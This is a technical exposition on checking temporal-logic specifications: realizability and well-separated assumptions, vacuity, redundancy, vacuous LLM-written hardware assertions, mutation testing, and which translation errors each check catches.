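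Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli studied this problem in 2010. Assumptions are well-separated if no system can force the environment to break them. Shahar Maoz and Jan Oliver Ringert later developed a test for this in GR(1) specifications. The test drops the system's start condition and step rules, replaces its recurring guarantees with "false", and solves the resulting game between system and environment. The system can then win only by making the assumptions fail, so if it can win from a state that the environment can reach, the assumptions aren't well-separated.

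Simple restrictions on form don't prevent the problem. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* adopts a common rule that recurring assumptions may mention only inputs. The two assumptions about users obey this rule, since GF req mentions only the input req, but the system can still break them.

Georgescu and colleagues' arbiter example shows how easily an assumption can go wrong. They describe an alternative repair that assumes the bus is unlocked whenever either device has a grant, and note that it preserves every guarantee. But this assumption is equivalent to the guarantee that the arbiter never grants on a locked bus, because each is the contrapositive of the other. If the arbiter sees the lock before it responds, it can grant anyway, which breaks the assumption, so it no longer has to meet the guarantee.

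### The robot that stopped trying

The same problem arose in robot software from Christopher Newport University. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates GR(1) specifications for supervisors, the programs that decide which action a robot should attempt next. It writes the formulas from a description of the robot's abilities, without a language model. The supervisor's output starts an action, and the result, completed or failed, arrives as an input at the next step. The system must reach its goal infinitely often, which it can do by finishing the task once, because the signal "finished" then stays true.

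A specification that requires an action to succeed is unrealizable if the environment can make every attempt fail. It needs the assumption that repeated attempts eventually succeed. Conner and colleagues first wrote this assumption for each action as GF(started → X completed), but the formula is too weak because the implication is true at any step where the action doesn't start. If the robot must log each failure before it tries again, the implication is true at every logging step, so the assumption holds even if all attempts fail.

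They then added a memory variable, pending, which becomes true when the action starts and stays true until it is completed. The assumption became GF(pending → X completed), and the unrealizable specifications became realizable. But the robot controls whether it tries again. If it gives up after a failure, pending stays true forever and completion becomes impossible, so the environment can't satisfy the assumption and the robot no longer has to finish the task.

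To find out whether the synthesized strategies did this, Conner and colleagues wrote an auditor that examines the strategy instead of the specification. It treats the strategy as a graph and explores every state the robot can reach. First it checks for dead ends and actions that don't follow the protocol of starts and results. Then it groups states that can reach one another and looks for a group in which the robot can circulate forever but from which it can never reach the goal. This takes time linear in the size of the graph.

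The table below shows the results for the five tasks in which actions could fail.

| Task | Assumption without memory | Assumption with memory | Audit of the strategy with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee maker | Realizable | Realizable | Passed |
| River-crossing puzzle | Unrealizable | Realizable | Passed |
| Delivery robot | Unrealizable | Realizable | Goal unreachable from some states |
| Delivery robot with doors | Unrealizable | Realizable | Goal unreachable from some states |
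| Quadcopter | Realizable | Realizable | Goal unreachable from some states |

For the delivery robot, the team tried two ways of encoding the actions and 22 orders of declaring the variables, since the order can affect which winning strategy the solver finds. All 44 specifications with memory were realizable, but every strategy failed the audit. Under one strategy, the robot could enter a cycle of three states in which it repeatedly tried to put an item down and never moved again. There is less evidence for the last two rows, with one audited strategy for the robot with doors and one for each encoding of the quadcopter.

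Solving time and memory use were weak signs of the problem. For the delivery robot, the realizability check took 1.4 to 2 times as long as it did for a formulation that produced usable supervisors, and peak memory use differed by no more than 6%. Conner and colleagues also tried adding a guarantee that the robot retries every pending action infinitely often. In both specifications they tested, the solver returned the same strategy as before, because a strategy that breaks the assumption doesn't have to meet the new guarantee either.

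The formulation that worked in every task has no assumption about success and requires that, infinitely often, either the robot reaches its goal or an action fails. This is a weaker guarantee, because a robot whose actions fail forever satisfies it. The robot is certain to reach its goal only if the number of failures is finite. Passing the audit doesn't prove success either, because a strategy can pass even if it stays forever in a cycle whose exit it never takes.

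The well-separation test flagged the assumption with memory in all five tasks, including the two whose strategies passed the audit. It also flagged harmless specifications. One assumption for the delivery robot was that it never carries two items at once. The test ignores the system's own rules, including the one that forbids picking up a second item, so it found a way for the system to break the assumption. Conner and colleagues rewrote this type of assumption to constrain the next step instead of the present one, which left the set of possible traces unchanged. In all seven specifications they compared, the flag disappeared and the strategies stayed the same. The test therefore helps locate suspicious assumptions, but a flag doesn't show that a particular strategy misbehaves.

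### Requirements in restricted English and from language models

In NASA's FRET, which accepts only restricted English, the engineer marks which variables are inputs and which are outputs, and a checker such as Kind 2 then tests the formulas for realizability. Variables can be numbers as well as true-or-false values, which makes the problem undecidable in general, so the checker sometimes returns no verdict. When a set of requirements is unrealizable, FRET can identify small groups that conflict and show an example of the conflict. A fixed program translates the English into formulas, so an unrealizable result is usually due to the requirements, missing assumptions or the marking of the variables.

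When a language model does the translation, the formulas are another possible cause. Quansah and Bonnah check formulas one at a time, and Andresel and colleagues check sets for consistency, so neither approach considers whether the system or its environment controls each atom. *Natural Synthesis* comes closer. Its researchers wrote English descriptions of 57 hardware specifications, naming the inputs and outputs, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro translated them into a format that lists inputs, outputs and formulas. Gemini then designed a circuit for each specification, and a model checker checked the circuit against both Gemini's specification and the reference.

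On average over three runs, 33.7 circuits satisfied the model's own specification, but only 25.7 also satisfied the reference. The checker therefore didn't confirm about eight circuits, nearly a quarter of the successes, against the reference. Some of these may be time-outs or legitimate readings of an ambiguous description. A direct comparison of the formulas was less conclusive. Spot proved 9.3 of the 57 translations equivalent to the reference and 8.7 different, 26.3 comparisons timed out, and 12.7 translations still had syntax errors after three attempts. The main results count solved specifications and don't separate unrealizable translations from other failures, so they don't show how often a realizability check would have exposed a mistake.

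## When does a formula hold for the wrong reason?

The robot that gave up on its task satisfied its specification by making an assumption fail. A system can also satisfy a formula because part of the formula has no effect on whether it holds. Suppose nobody has connected an arbiter's request line, so req is never true. The arbiter then satisfies G(req → F grant) even if it can't issue a grant. A model checker reports that the formula holds, and an engineer may take this as evidence that the arbiter answers requests.

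Beatty and Bryant noticed this problem early and named it antecedent failure, because the antecedent (the condition before the arrow) never becomes true. In 1997, Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh at IBM treated it as one case of a wider problem, vacuity. A formula holds vacuously in a system if the system satisfies it and some part of the formula has no effect on that result. The IBM group gave an efficient test for vacuity in a restricted class of formulas, and two years later Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the test to more expressive logics.

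### Strengthening a formula and checking it again

A program can test whether part of a formula matters by replacing that part with the value that makes the formula hardest to satisfy, then running the model checker again. If the system still passes, the original part was irrelevant.

The hardest value depends on the part's polarity. A part is positive if it is under an even number of negations and negative if it is under an odd number, counting the left side of an arrow as negated. The program replaces a positive part with false and a negative part with true. The opposite choices would be useless, since replacing grant with true in the running example gives a formula that every system satisfies.

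For G(req → F grant), there are two atoms to replace:

1. The atom grant is positive, so it becomes false. F false is false at every step, which leaves G(req → false), or G ¬req.
2. The atom req is negative, so it becomes true. This leaves G F grant, which requires grants to keep coming whether or not there are requests.

Both formulas are stronger than the original, so every trace that satisfies either one also satisfies G(req → F grant). The table shows three systems that pass the original check.

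| System | G ¬req | G F grant | What the original pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request line disconnected, no grants | True | False | Nothing about grants |
| Requests arrive, but the arbiter grants on a fixed rota | False | True | Grants keep coming, whatever the requests |
| Requests come and go, and the arbiter grants only in reply | False | False | Every request gets a grant, and both atoms matter |

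The test needs one extra run for each occurrence of an atom. Larger parts need no runs of their own, because a system that passes with a whole part replaced by its hardest value also passes with any one atom inside that part replaced by its own hardest value.

A vacuity check that replaces one occurrence of an atom at a time can miss a tautology when an atom occurs twice. Take the tautology G(req → F req) and a system in which requests occur but eventually stop. Replacing the first req with true gives G F req, and replacing the second with false gives G ¬req. The system violates both, so the check reports no vacuity, even though every system satisfies the original formula.

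A later definition replaces all occurrences of a subformula at once with a fresh atom x, whose value may be anything at each step. G(x → F x) is true for every choice of x, so this version does detect the tautology. But it misses other faults. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* points out that grant ∨ (up U grant) means the same as up U grant, so its first grant is unnecessary. Replacing only that occurrence reveals the fault, but the later definition misses it because replacing both changes the formula's meaning.

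### Interesting witnesses

If a formula passes without being vacuous, an engineer may still want to see a success. An interesting witness is a trace of the system on which the formula is true and every part of it matters. For the running example, the trace has to satisfy the formula and violate both of the stronger versions:

G(req → F grant) ∧ F req ∧ F G ¬grant

The last condition means that grants stop at some point. Trace A from the opening example, with requests at steps 0 and 1 and a single grant at step 1, satisfies all three conditions.

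A program can get an interesting witness by asking the model checker to verify the negation of the whole conjunction. If the system has such a witness, the check fails and the model checker returns the witness as its counterexample. The engineer can then compare it with the English requirement and may find, for example, that the grant arrives at an unexpected step.

Some systems pass non-vacuously but have no interesting witness. An arbiter that satisfies G(req → F grant) might have one trace on which requests and grants continue forever and another on which neither ever occurs. The first trace violates G ¬req and the second violates G F grant, but no single trace violates both. Many hardware tools only check whether the condition before the arrow can occur. This check finds a disconnected request line but misses an arbiter that issues grants on a fixed rota, regardless of requests.

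### How often it happened, and how much it mattered

The IBM team wrote that, in their experience, typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously during the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The figure comes from working experience in the 1990s with formulas written by people, so it isn't a rate to expect from a language model.

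Later work is more cautious about "always". Purandare and Somenzi write in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that vacuous properties "often signal problems in the model, its environment, or the properties themselves". Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users value many vacuity reports highly but see others as meaningless. They rank reports by the probability that the stronger formula would hold on a random trace. If a coin flip sets each atom at each step, a request will eventually occur, so G ¬req has probability 0. Grants will keep occurring, so G F grant has probability 1. A system that satisfies G ¬req is therefore much more suspicious than one that satisfies G F grant, which matches the table above, where the disconnected line is a fault but the fixed rota may be a sensible design.

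Some requirements have conditions that are meant never to occur. For example, a traffic controller may need to raise an alarm if two directions are green together, which never happens in a correct controller. A vacuity check will flag the alarm requirement, but the engineer should keep it.

### Testing for vacuity before a system exists

Engineers can test for inherent vacuity, introduced earlier, before any system exists. Dana Fisman, Orna Kupferman, Sarai Sheinvald-Faragy and Moshe Vardi, who wrote *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, define it with the same fresh atom x: some part of the formula can become x without changing the formula's meaning, whatever values x takes. Their example is

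G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant)

A grant must eventually follow whether or not the device is busy, so this means G F grant, and busy is irrelevant.

A satisfiability solver can perform this test. Let φ be the formula and φ′ the same formula with x in place of the chosen part. The solver searches for a trace that satisfies φ ∧ ¬φ′. If none exists, φ implies φ′ for every x, so the chosen part is irrelevant. In the busy example, φ ∧ ¬φ′ requires grants both to continue forever and to stop, which is impossible. For G(req → F grant) with x in place of req, the solver finds a trace with no requests or grants on which x is true at step 0, so replacing req changes the meaning. Replacing grant does too. The running example is therefore not inherently vacuous, although particular systems can satisfy it vacuously.

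Inherent vacuity can also be defined by requiring that every system that satisfies the formula does so vacuously. Fisman and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent. Suppose each part of the formula matters in some system that satisfies it. Combining these systems gives one that may start as any of them. The combined system satisfies the formula, and every part matters in it. So if every system that satisfies a formula does so vacuously, one particular part must be irrelevant in all of them.

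The test takes polynomial space, as does checking satisfiability. If the atoms are divided between a system and its environment, the test takes doubly exponential time, as does checking realizability. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, adapted the idea to GR(1), the fragment that many synthesis tools accept. They check whole elements of a specification and single values of a variable for vacuity, again using satisfiability tests, and compute a vacuity core to help locate the cause. On benchmark specifications from the literature, they found that vacuity was common and that removing vacuous elements could significantly shorten synthesis.

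Every tautology with at least one atom is inherently vacuous, since replacing that atom everywhere with any other formula leaves the result true on every trace. An author who calls a formula "vacuous" may therefore mean either that it is a tautology, which a solver can prove from the formula alone, or that a particular system satisfies it for an irrelevant reason. G(req → F grant) is vacuous in the second sense for the arbiter with the disconnected line, but the formula itself is fine. A reported rate of vacuous formulas is hard to interpret unless the author says which test was used.

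### Formulas that add nothing to the set

A formula is redundant if the other formulas in the set already imply it. A solver can detect redundancy with the implication test described earlier. For example, G F grant implies G(req → F grant), so the second formula is redundant in any specification that contains the first.

Requirements documents often state the same requirement more than once, so redundancy is weaker evidence of an error than a contradiction is. It is most informative when the English sentences clearly differ. Suppose a translator reverses the implication in "nothing is granted without a request" and writes G(req → F grant), which is already the translation of "every request is eventually granted". The redundancy test shows that one of the two formulas is superfluous. Since neither English sentence implies the other, at least one translation must be wrong.

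Comparing formulas in pairs can miss redundant ones. For example, G(req → F approve) and G(approve → F pay) together imply G(req → F pay), but neither implies it alone. A program that deletes redundant formulas should also delete them one at a time and test again after each deletion. If two formulas are equivalent, each makes the other redundant, and deleting both would lose the requirement.

### Triggers that can never occur

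A requirement of the form G(trigger → response) is useful only if its trigger can occur. In the earlier request example, G(req → F grant) and G ¬grant were consistent, but both could hold only if no request ever occurred.

Adding F req, as recommended there, exposes the problem, and the same test works for every other trigger in the specification. Adding triggers one at a time is better because two legitimate triggers may exclude each other. For example, a device may choose between two modes at startup, each with its own requirements.

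A trigger that can occur once may still be impossible later. Suppose a third party's rule allows at most one grant ever, which in LTL is G(grant → X G ¬grant). Together with G(req → F grant), this rule allows a request at step 0 and a grant at step 1, so the two formulas are satisfiable with F req. But no request can occur after that grant. Adding G F req, which requires requests to keep arriving, reveals this conflict by making the set unsatisfiable.

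If requests are an input, a realizability check finds both problems without any added formula, because the environment can send the request that the specification rules out. The trigger test is still useful when nobody has divided the atoms into inputs and outputs, or when the trigger is one of the system's own actions.

### Hardware assertions written by language models

Most of the evidence on vacuity in machine-written formulas comes from chip design, where engineers write requirements as SystemVerilog Assertions, a notation that refers to named signals and clock cycles. About 80% of the projects that use assertions use this notation (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*). The assertion a |-> b requires b in the same cycle as a, much like G(a → b), while a |=> b requires b one cycle later, like G(a → X b). A model checker such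 as Cadence's JasperGold then checks the assertions against the design's code.

Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, counted vacuous assertions from two frameworks that use language models. SANGAM, which they helped to develop, refines its assertions using a formal tool's logs. AssertionForge organizes the specification and the design into a graph of signals and components, from which the model writes assertions. Mali and Karfa ran both on i2c, a controller for a serial bus, and on a benchmark design called GA_68.

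| Design | Framework | Assertions | Vacuous | Share | Formal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i2c | SANGAM | 245 | 72 | 29.4% | 85.9% |
| i2c | AssertionForge | 256 | 58 | 22.7% | 73.4% |
| GA_68 | SANGAM | 180 | 39 | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| GA_68 | AssertionForge | 224 | 75 | 33.5% | 70.3% |

Overall, 244 of 905 assertions, or 27%, were vacuous. The paper prints 35.88% in the last row, but 75 of 224 is 33.5%. The printed figure would fit 75 of 209, so the total of 224 may be wrong. Because the denominator includes any assertions that failed, more than 27% of the passes were vacuous unless every assertion passed.

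Mali and Karfa attribute the problem largely to signal names that appear in the assertions but not in the design. In their example, a model wrote 20 assertions for a four-bit adder, and four of them used a signal that existed only in the written specification. One required the lowest bit of the sum to be the opposite of its correct value whenever the signal tmp was on, so it would fail on any working adder if tmp ever came on. This assertion's label contains the words "vacuous" and "wrong", so it may be a deliberate illustration. Missing names are a plausible cause, but the paper doesn't break the vacuous assertions down by cause. It also doesn't explain how assertions with missing names compiled, since a SystemVerilog compiler normally rejects them.

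They recommend extracting the real signal names first and instructing the model to use only those. This is sensible, but they also suggest replacing any remaining unknown name with the closest real one, which could turn a vacuous assertion into an active one about the wrong signal.

Vacuous assertions can also inflate coverage, which measures how much of the design the assertions check. Some coverage figures count all the logic that could influence the signals in an assertion, known as its cone of influence. An assertion about the adder's sum can therefore make the adder's logic count as covered even if the assertion's condition never occurs. A stricter measure, the proof core, counts only the logic that the proof needed. Mali and Karfa conclude that the coverage in their table is high primarily because of vacuous assertions, but they don't report coverage without them. On GA_68, the framework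 with the larger vacuous share had slightly lower formal coverage, so readers can't tell from the table alone how large the effect is.

A high pass rate can also mislead. In another test, a model wrote 15 assertions from a deliberately vague description of the adder and 8 from an even vaguer one. All of them passed, but formal coverage was 15.9% for the first set and 7.5% for the second.

### Asking the language model to judge vacuity

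*LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025), a framework for checking the security of chips, has the language model decide whether a property is vacuous. GPT-4o wrote properties from summaries of the design and its documentation. The prompt included nine theorems about vacuity, mostly from Kupferman and Vardi's work, and asked the model to label each property vacuous or non-vacuous. The model translated the remaining properties into assertions, which JasperGold checked. If coverage was below 80%, the model was prompted for more assertions.

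GPT-4o wrote 450 properties for eight designs. The researchers counted 377 as relevant and correct, and the model's vacuity check rejected 20 of those, or about 5%. This rate can't be compared directly with Mali and Karfa's 27%, because LASA's model judged properties before JasperGold checked them, and the designs were different. The published results don't include a count of the assertions that JasperGold found vacuous, so there is no way to tell how many the model missed.

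The prompt's instructions make the model's judgments hard to trust. Five of the nine theorems concern only how much computation a problem requires, so no property can satisfy or violate them. The prompt also conflicts with the paper, which describes discarding properties that violate at least one theorem, whereas the prompt tells the model that a property must fail at least one condition to count as non-vacuous.

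One rejected property required a counter to decrease by one whenever it was above 1. Ankireddy and colleagues call it potentially vacuous because the counter might be stuck at 0 or 1. A model checker could settle this by searching for a reachable state in which the counter is above 1. If one exists, LASA has discarded a useful check. If none exists, the discarded property was evidence of a possible bug in the design.

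LASA's final assertions reached average coverage of about 88%, and they exposed five bugs in a deliberately faulty chip design from a security competition. One bug let a receiver report parity errors when parity checking was off. An assertion that fails can't have passed vacuously, so the assertions that exposed these bugs were checking something. The prompts for this part of the work also included threat models and other security details. The paper doesn't report how many bugs the framework missed.

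### Testing assertions on faulty designs

Another approach is to change the design instead of the formula. A program inserts a small fault to make a mutant of the design, then checks whether the assertions fail. If they still pass, they can't detect that fault. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, built a refinement loop on this idea. GPT-5.4 writes a harness, which consists of assertions, assumptions and helper logic. In each round, the program tests the harness on 20 mutants using open-source formal tools. The score is the effective kill rate:

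killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − invalid mutants)

A mutant is invalid if its edit doesn't produce meaningful hardware. If the score is below 85%, the surviving mutants go back to the language model, which strengthens the harness for another round.

| Design | Best kill rate | Round |
|---|---|---|
| UART receiver | 90.0% | 1 |
| Full UART | 90.0% | 1 |
| Small processor (UP8) | 100.0% | 1 |
| SHA3 hash circuit | 100.0% | 1 |
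| Display controller (VGA) | 90.0% | 2 |
| Signal-processing circuit (FFT) | 93.8% | 2 |
| Memory controller (SDRAM) | 36.8% | 4 |

Here the formal tools determine whether each fault goes undetected, so the score doesn't depend on the language model's evaluation of its own work. But four of the seven designs reached their best score in the first round, so the results are stronger evidence about the first harness than about the benefit of refinement.

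Some surviving mutants are harmless. For example, editing a delay annotation that the formal tools ignore produces a mutant that behaves exactly like the original. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also classify as equivalent some timing changes whose effects don't appear within the cycles that the proof explores. They attribute the low SDRAM score largely to such changes. Those mutants may be faulty in ways that a proof covering more cycles would reveal, so "not observed" would be a more accurate label than "equivalent".

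The score also applies to the whole harness, so a score of 100% doesn't show that every assertion is useful. One strong assertion could kill most of the mutants while several others are vacuous. AssertCoder, another framework that Mali and Karfa describe, instead counts the mutants that each assertion detects and removes any that detect none. This would remove many vacuous assertions, though it could also remove a sound one if none of the mutants contained the fault it checks for.

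| | LASA | Quality-aware flow |
|---|---|---|
| What judges the assertions | A language model, using nine theorems | Formal tools, using faulty designs |
| What it judges | Each property separately | The whole harness |
| Threshold for another round | Coverage below 80% | Kill rate below 85% |
| Main result | About 88% average coverage and five bugs found | At least 90% killed on six of seven designs |

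Mutation testing, like vacuity testing, is limited because it takes the existing design as its point of comparison. Mali and Karfa gave a language model an adder with a faulty carry rule and asked for assertions based on its code. Only 5 of the 14 assertions held on a correct adder. A harness that describes the faulty carry could still score well on mutants of the faulty adder. If one of those mutants repaired the carry, it would fail the harness, and the program would count the repair as a killed mutant. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also gave the model the design's code when it wrote the first harness, so their kill rates can't rule out this kind of error.

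## Which translation errors does each check catch?

Whether a check catches a translation error depends largely on the error's direction, meaning whether the wrong formula is weaker than the intended one, stronger, or neither. A weaker formula allows every trace that the intended formula allows and at least one that it should forbid. A stronger formula forbids every trace that the intended formula forbids and at least one that it should allow. A formula that is neither allows some traces it should forbid and forbids some it should allow.

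### Seven wrong translations

The requirements "every request is eventually granted" and "nothing is granted without a request" translate correctly to G(req → F grant) and G(grant → req). In each step, the environment sets req, and the system sees it before setting grant. This pair passes every check. A system that grants exactly when there is a request satisfies both formulas, and neither formula implies the other.

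The table shows the results for seven wrong versions of the first requirement, each paired with a correct companion. The atom cancel in the last row is an output of the system.

| Wrong translation | Compared with G(req → F grant) | Valid? | Realizable alone? | Realizable with the companion? | Redundant formula in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(req → F req) | Weaker | Yes | Yes | Yes | The translation |
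| G(req ∧ F grant) | Stronger | No | No | No | The companion |
| G F grant | Stronger | No | Yes | No | None |
| G(req → X grant) | Stronger | No | Yes | No | None |
| G(grant → F req) | Neither | No | Yes | Yes | The translation |
| F(req → grant) | Weaker | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| G(req → F cancel) | Neither | No | Yes | Yes | None |

The table has no columns for satisfiability and consistency because all seven formulas pass both checks. A trace on which req, grant and cancel are true at every step satisfies the companion and every formula in the table. The consistency check in Andresel and colleagues' toolchain would therefore not flag any of these errors.

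A trace in which every atom is always true satisfies any set of formulas without negation, because "and", "or", "if-then", G, F, X and U all produce true formulas from true parts. A satisfiability or consistency check can therefore raise an alarm only if the set contains a negation. If a document only lists things that must happen and the translator adds no negation, the translation will pass the consistency check, however bad it is.

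**G(req → F req)** is the repeated-atom tautology described earlier, so it is also inherently vacuous and redundant in any set of formulas. A system that never grants anything satisfies it.

**G(req ∧ F grant)** requires a request at every step, which makes it unrealizable, as we saw earlier. The formula also makes the companion redundant, because if there is always a request, a grant can't occur without one. Neither English sentence implies the other, so the redundancy is further evidence of an error.

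`G F grant` is realizable alone because the system can grant at every step. It is unrealizable together with its companion formula, which allows grants only during requests, because the environment can stop sending requests.

**G(req → X grant)** requires a grant one step after each request. If the environment sends a single request at step 0, the grant due at step 1 violates the companion. This violation doesn't show which formula is wrong. If the author meant a grant at the next step, one of the readings mentioned earlier, the companion would be the formula to change.

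**G(grant → F req)** has its two atoms swapped. It requires a request at the same step as each grant or later, which the companion formula already guarantees. The pair is realizable, since the system can satisfy it by never granting, and only the redundancy check flags the mistake. A tool that deletes redundant formulas without reporting them would hide the mistake.

**F(req → grant)** is true if at least one step has no request or has a grant. It is not valid, because a trace with constant requests and no grants violates it. A system can satisfy both it and the companion by answering a request at step 0 and ignoring all later ones.

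**G(req → F cancel)** has the right structure but the wrong response. A system that cancels every request and never grants one satisfies the pair, so no check catches the error. If users did the cancelling, a check would catch it, because cancel would be an input and the formula would be unrealizable. The environment could send a request and never cancel it.

The vacuity check needs a system, so this example uses an arbiter that grants exactly when there is a request. The arbiter violates all three stronger formulas on a trace with one request at step 0, and a model checker would return a counterexample for each. It satisfies G(req → F req), G(grant → F req) and F(req → grant). Of these, a vacuity check flags only G(req → F req), and only if it replaces both occurrences of req at once. The arbiter violates G(req → F cancel) if it has a cancel signal that it never uses. If it has no cancel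 signal, a model checker would normally reject the unknown name.

### The rule for weaker and stronger errors

To see why the table has this pattern, let S be the correct set of formulas, and let S′ be the set after an error replaces one formula φ with a weaker formula φ′.

1. If S is satisfiable, so is S′. Some trace satisfies every formula in S, including φ. Since φ′ is weaker, the trace satisfies φ′ too, and the other formulas haven't changed.
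2. If S is realizable, so is S′. A winning strategy for S produces only traces that satisfy S. By the same argument, all of those traces satisfy S′, so the same strategy wins.

Satisfiability, consistency and realizability checks never catch an error that only weakens a sound specification, no matter how many formulas it weakens.

The validity check has the opposite limitation and never catches an error that only strengthens the formula. If φ is not valid, some trace violates it. That trace also violates any formula stronger than φ, since the stronger formula implies φ. So no stronger formula is valid, and the check doesn't flag it.

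Under the rule, some alarms are impossible, but none are guaranteed. For example, G(req → grant) is stronger than the intended formula because it requires the grant at the same step, yet it passes every check. The system receives the request first and can grant it immediately, which also satisfies the companion. F(req → grant) is weaker than the intended formula, but the validity check misses it because the formula still forbids one kind of trace.

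The rule also applies to sets of formulas. On its own, G(grant → F req) is neither weaker nor stronger than the intended formula. But the companion formula already implies it, so the wrong pair is weaker than the correct pair, and the realizability check could not catch the error.

Errors that strengthen a formula and errors that weaken it can both trigger a redundancy alarm, and the flagged formula gives a clue to which kind occurred. Suppose no formula in the correct set is redundant. An error that only strengthens φ can't make φ redundant, because if the other formulas implied the stronger version, they would also imply the correct φ. An error that only weakens φ can't make any other formula redundant, because the correct set would then have the same redundancy. The companion formula is redundant next to G(req ∧ F grant), so that error can't be one that only weakens.

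One of the rule's two conditions is that the correct set must itself be satisfiable or realizable. If the requirements conflict, a weak translation can hide the conflict. For example, G(req → F grant), G ¬grant and F req are inconsistent. If the translator writes F(req → grant) for the first requirement, a trace with one request and no grants satisfies all three formulas, so the check raises no alarm.

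The formula must also be a guarantee, meaning something the system has to satisfy. For an assumption about the environment, the directions are reversed, because a weaker assumption makes a specification harder to meet. The bus arbiter from the section on realizability needs the assumption G F unlocked, meaning that the bus always becomes free again. Under the weaker assumption F unlocked, the environment can free the bus at step 0 and then lock it forever, so the specification becomes unrealizable and the check catches the mistake. The stronger assumption G unlocked passes the check, although the real bus is sometimes locked.

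### The mistakes that people make

The best catalogue of mistakes in linear temporal logic covers mistakes made by people. *Little Tricky Logic* reports four surveys that researchers at Brown University ran between 2020 and 2022. Three were of students in a logic course, and one was of 29 researchers who had used the logic before. In the last three surveys, participants translated English into formulas, explained formulas in English and judged whether traces satisfied formulas. One of the English sentences has the same structure as the running example, with a red light in place of the request and a blue light in place of the grant.

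Translating from English caused the most trouble. The students got 47% of these answers wrong in both surveys, and the researchers got 28% wrong. Two of the study's authors sorted the mistakes into eleven categories, refining the definitions over eight rounds. In a final test on 28 formulas, their labels agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.91).

Most of these categories describe a change to a formula, so we can work out whether each one makes the formula stronger or weaker. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents the categories as rewrite rules, such as "replace G α with α" or "replace F α with α". The tutor applies these rules to a correct formula to generate the wrong options in a multiple-choice question.

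Whether a rewrite makes a formula stronger or weaker depends on how the new part compares with the old one and on the part's polarity, which the section on vacuity defined. At any step, G α implies α, and α implies F α, so dropping a G weakens that part and dropping an F strengthens it. Strengthening or weakening a positive part does the same to the whole formula, while changing a negative part has the opposite effect. For example, if the translator drops "authorized" from G(req ∧ authorized → F grant), the condition becomes weaker, but the formula becomes stronger because the condition is a negative part.

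The table below applies this to common types of error. The intended formula is again G(req → F grant), except in the last two rows, and the companion is in the set.

| Error type | Wrong formula | Direction | Checks that expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing G | req → F grant | Weaker | None |
| Missing F | G(req → grant) | Stronger | None |
| F in place of G | F(req → F grant) | Weaker | None |
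| G in place of F | G(req → G grant) | Stronger | Realizability, with the companion |
| Wrong scope | G req → F grant | Weaker | None |
| Swapped implication | G(F grant → req) | Neither | Redundancy |
| "And" for "implies" | G(req ∧ F grant) | Stronger | Realizability and redundancy |
| Wrong atom | G(req → F cancel) | Neither | None, if cancel is an output |
| Repeated atom | G(req → F req) | Weaker | Validity and redundancy |
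| Dropped condition | G F grant | Stronger | Realizability, with the companion |
| Dropped obligation | G(req → F grant), for "granted and logged" | Weaker | None |
| Missing negation | G start, for "never start" | Neither | Consistency, if another formula forbids starting |

**Wrong operators.** A missing G was the most common error when participants translated from English. Without the G, req → F grant only covers a request at step 0, so the system may ignore every later request. All the checks pass this formula. They also pass F(red ∧ X G ¬red), a typical mistranslation by the researchers of "the red light is on in exactly one state". This formula is weaker than the sentence because it also allows the light to be on in any number of earlier states.

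Confusing until (U) with weak until (W) can make a formula too strong or too weak. "No grant before the first request" is ¬grant W req. Writing U instead also requires that a request eventually occurs, which the environment can prevent, so a realizability check catches the mistake. Writing W where U is needed makes the formula weaker, and neither a satisfiability check nor a realizability check can reveal that.

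Experts can also overestimate what a satisfiability check would catch. *Little Tricky Logic* describes (G red) U (¬red) as a common mistake and calls it unsatisfiable, but it is true on every trace that starts with the light off, because U then has no earlier steps to constrain. If the light went off only later, G red would have to be true at step 0, which is impossible. The formula therefore means only that the light is off at step 0, and it passes the check.

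**Wrong scope.** G applies only to what immediately follows it, so dropping the brackets from G(req → F grant) gives G req → F grant, which means (G req) → F grant. This is equivalent to both F(req → grant) from the first table and F(req → F grant). Missing brackets and a wrong operator thus produce equivalent weak formulas, and a solver can't show which error occurred.

Scope errors can strengthen a formula as well as weaken it. One of the tutor's rules moves a part out of the right side of U. Moving F alarm out turns wait U (open ∧ F alarm) into (wait U open) ∧ F alarm, which is weaker because the alarm may now sound before the opening. Moving G quiet out turns wait U (open ∧ G quiet) into (wait U open) ∧ G quiet, which is stronger because quiet must now be true from step 0.

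**Swapped implications.** The running example can be reversed in several ways. G(grant → F req) is redundant given the companion, while G(F grant → req) makes the companion redundant, because it already requires a request whenever there is a grant. The redundancy check catches these two mistakes only when the document also states the converse requirement, as the companion happens to do here.

**Writing "and" for "implies"** always makes a positive part stronger, because α ∧ β implies α → β. Inside a G, it also requires the condition to hold at every step. If the condition is an input that the environment can make false, the formula is unrealizable. Sometimes a satisfiability check is enough to catch the mistake. For example, "The red light is never on twice in a row" is G(red → X ¬red). With "and", it becomes G(red ∧ X ¬red), which is unsatisfiable because it requires the light to be on at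 every step and off at the next.

Sources differ on how likely people are to make this mistake. *Little Tricky Logic* has a category that includes it, but Prasad and colleagues left it out of their tutor's options because the English sentence doesn't contain "and". If Prasad and colleagues are right, the checks are best at catching a mistake that people seldom make.

A translation that uses the wrong output, such as cancel instead of grant, usually passes the checks. Using an input in place of an output often makes the formula unrealizable, because the system can no longer produce the required response. The checks may therefore catch an atom of the wrong kind, but they catch a wrong atom of the right kind only if the formula conflicts with another one.

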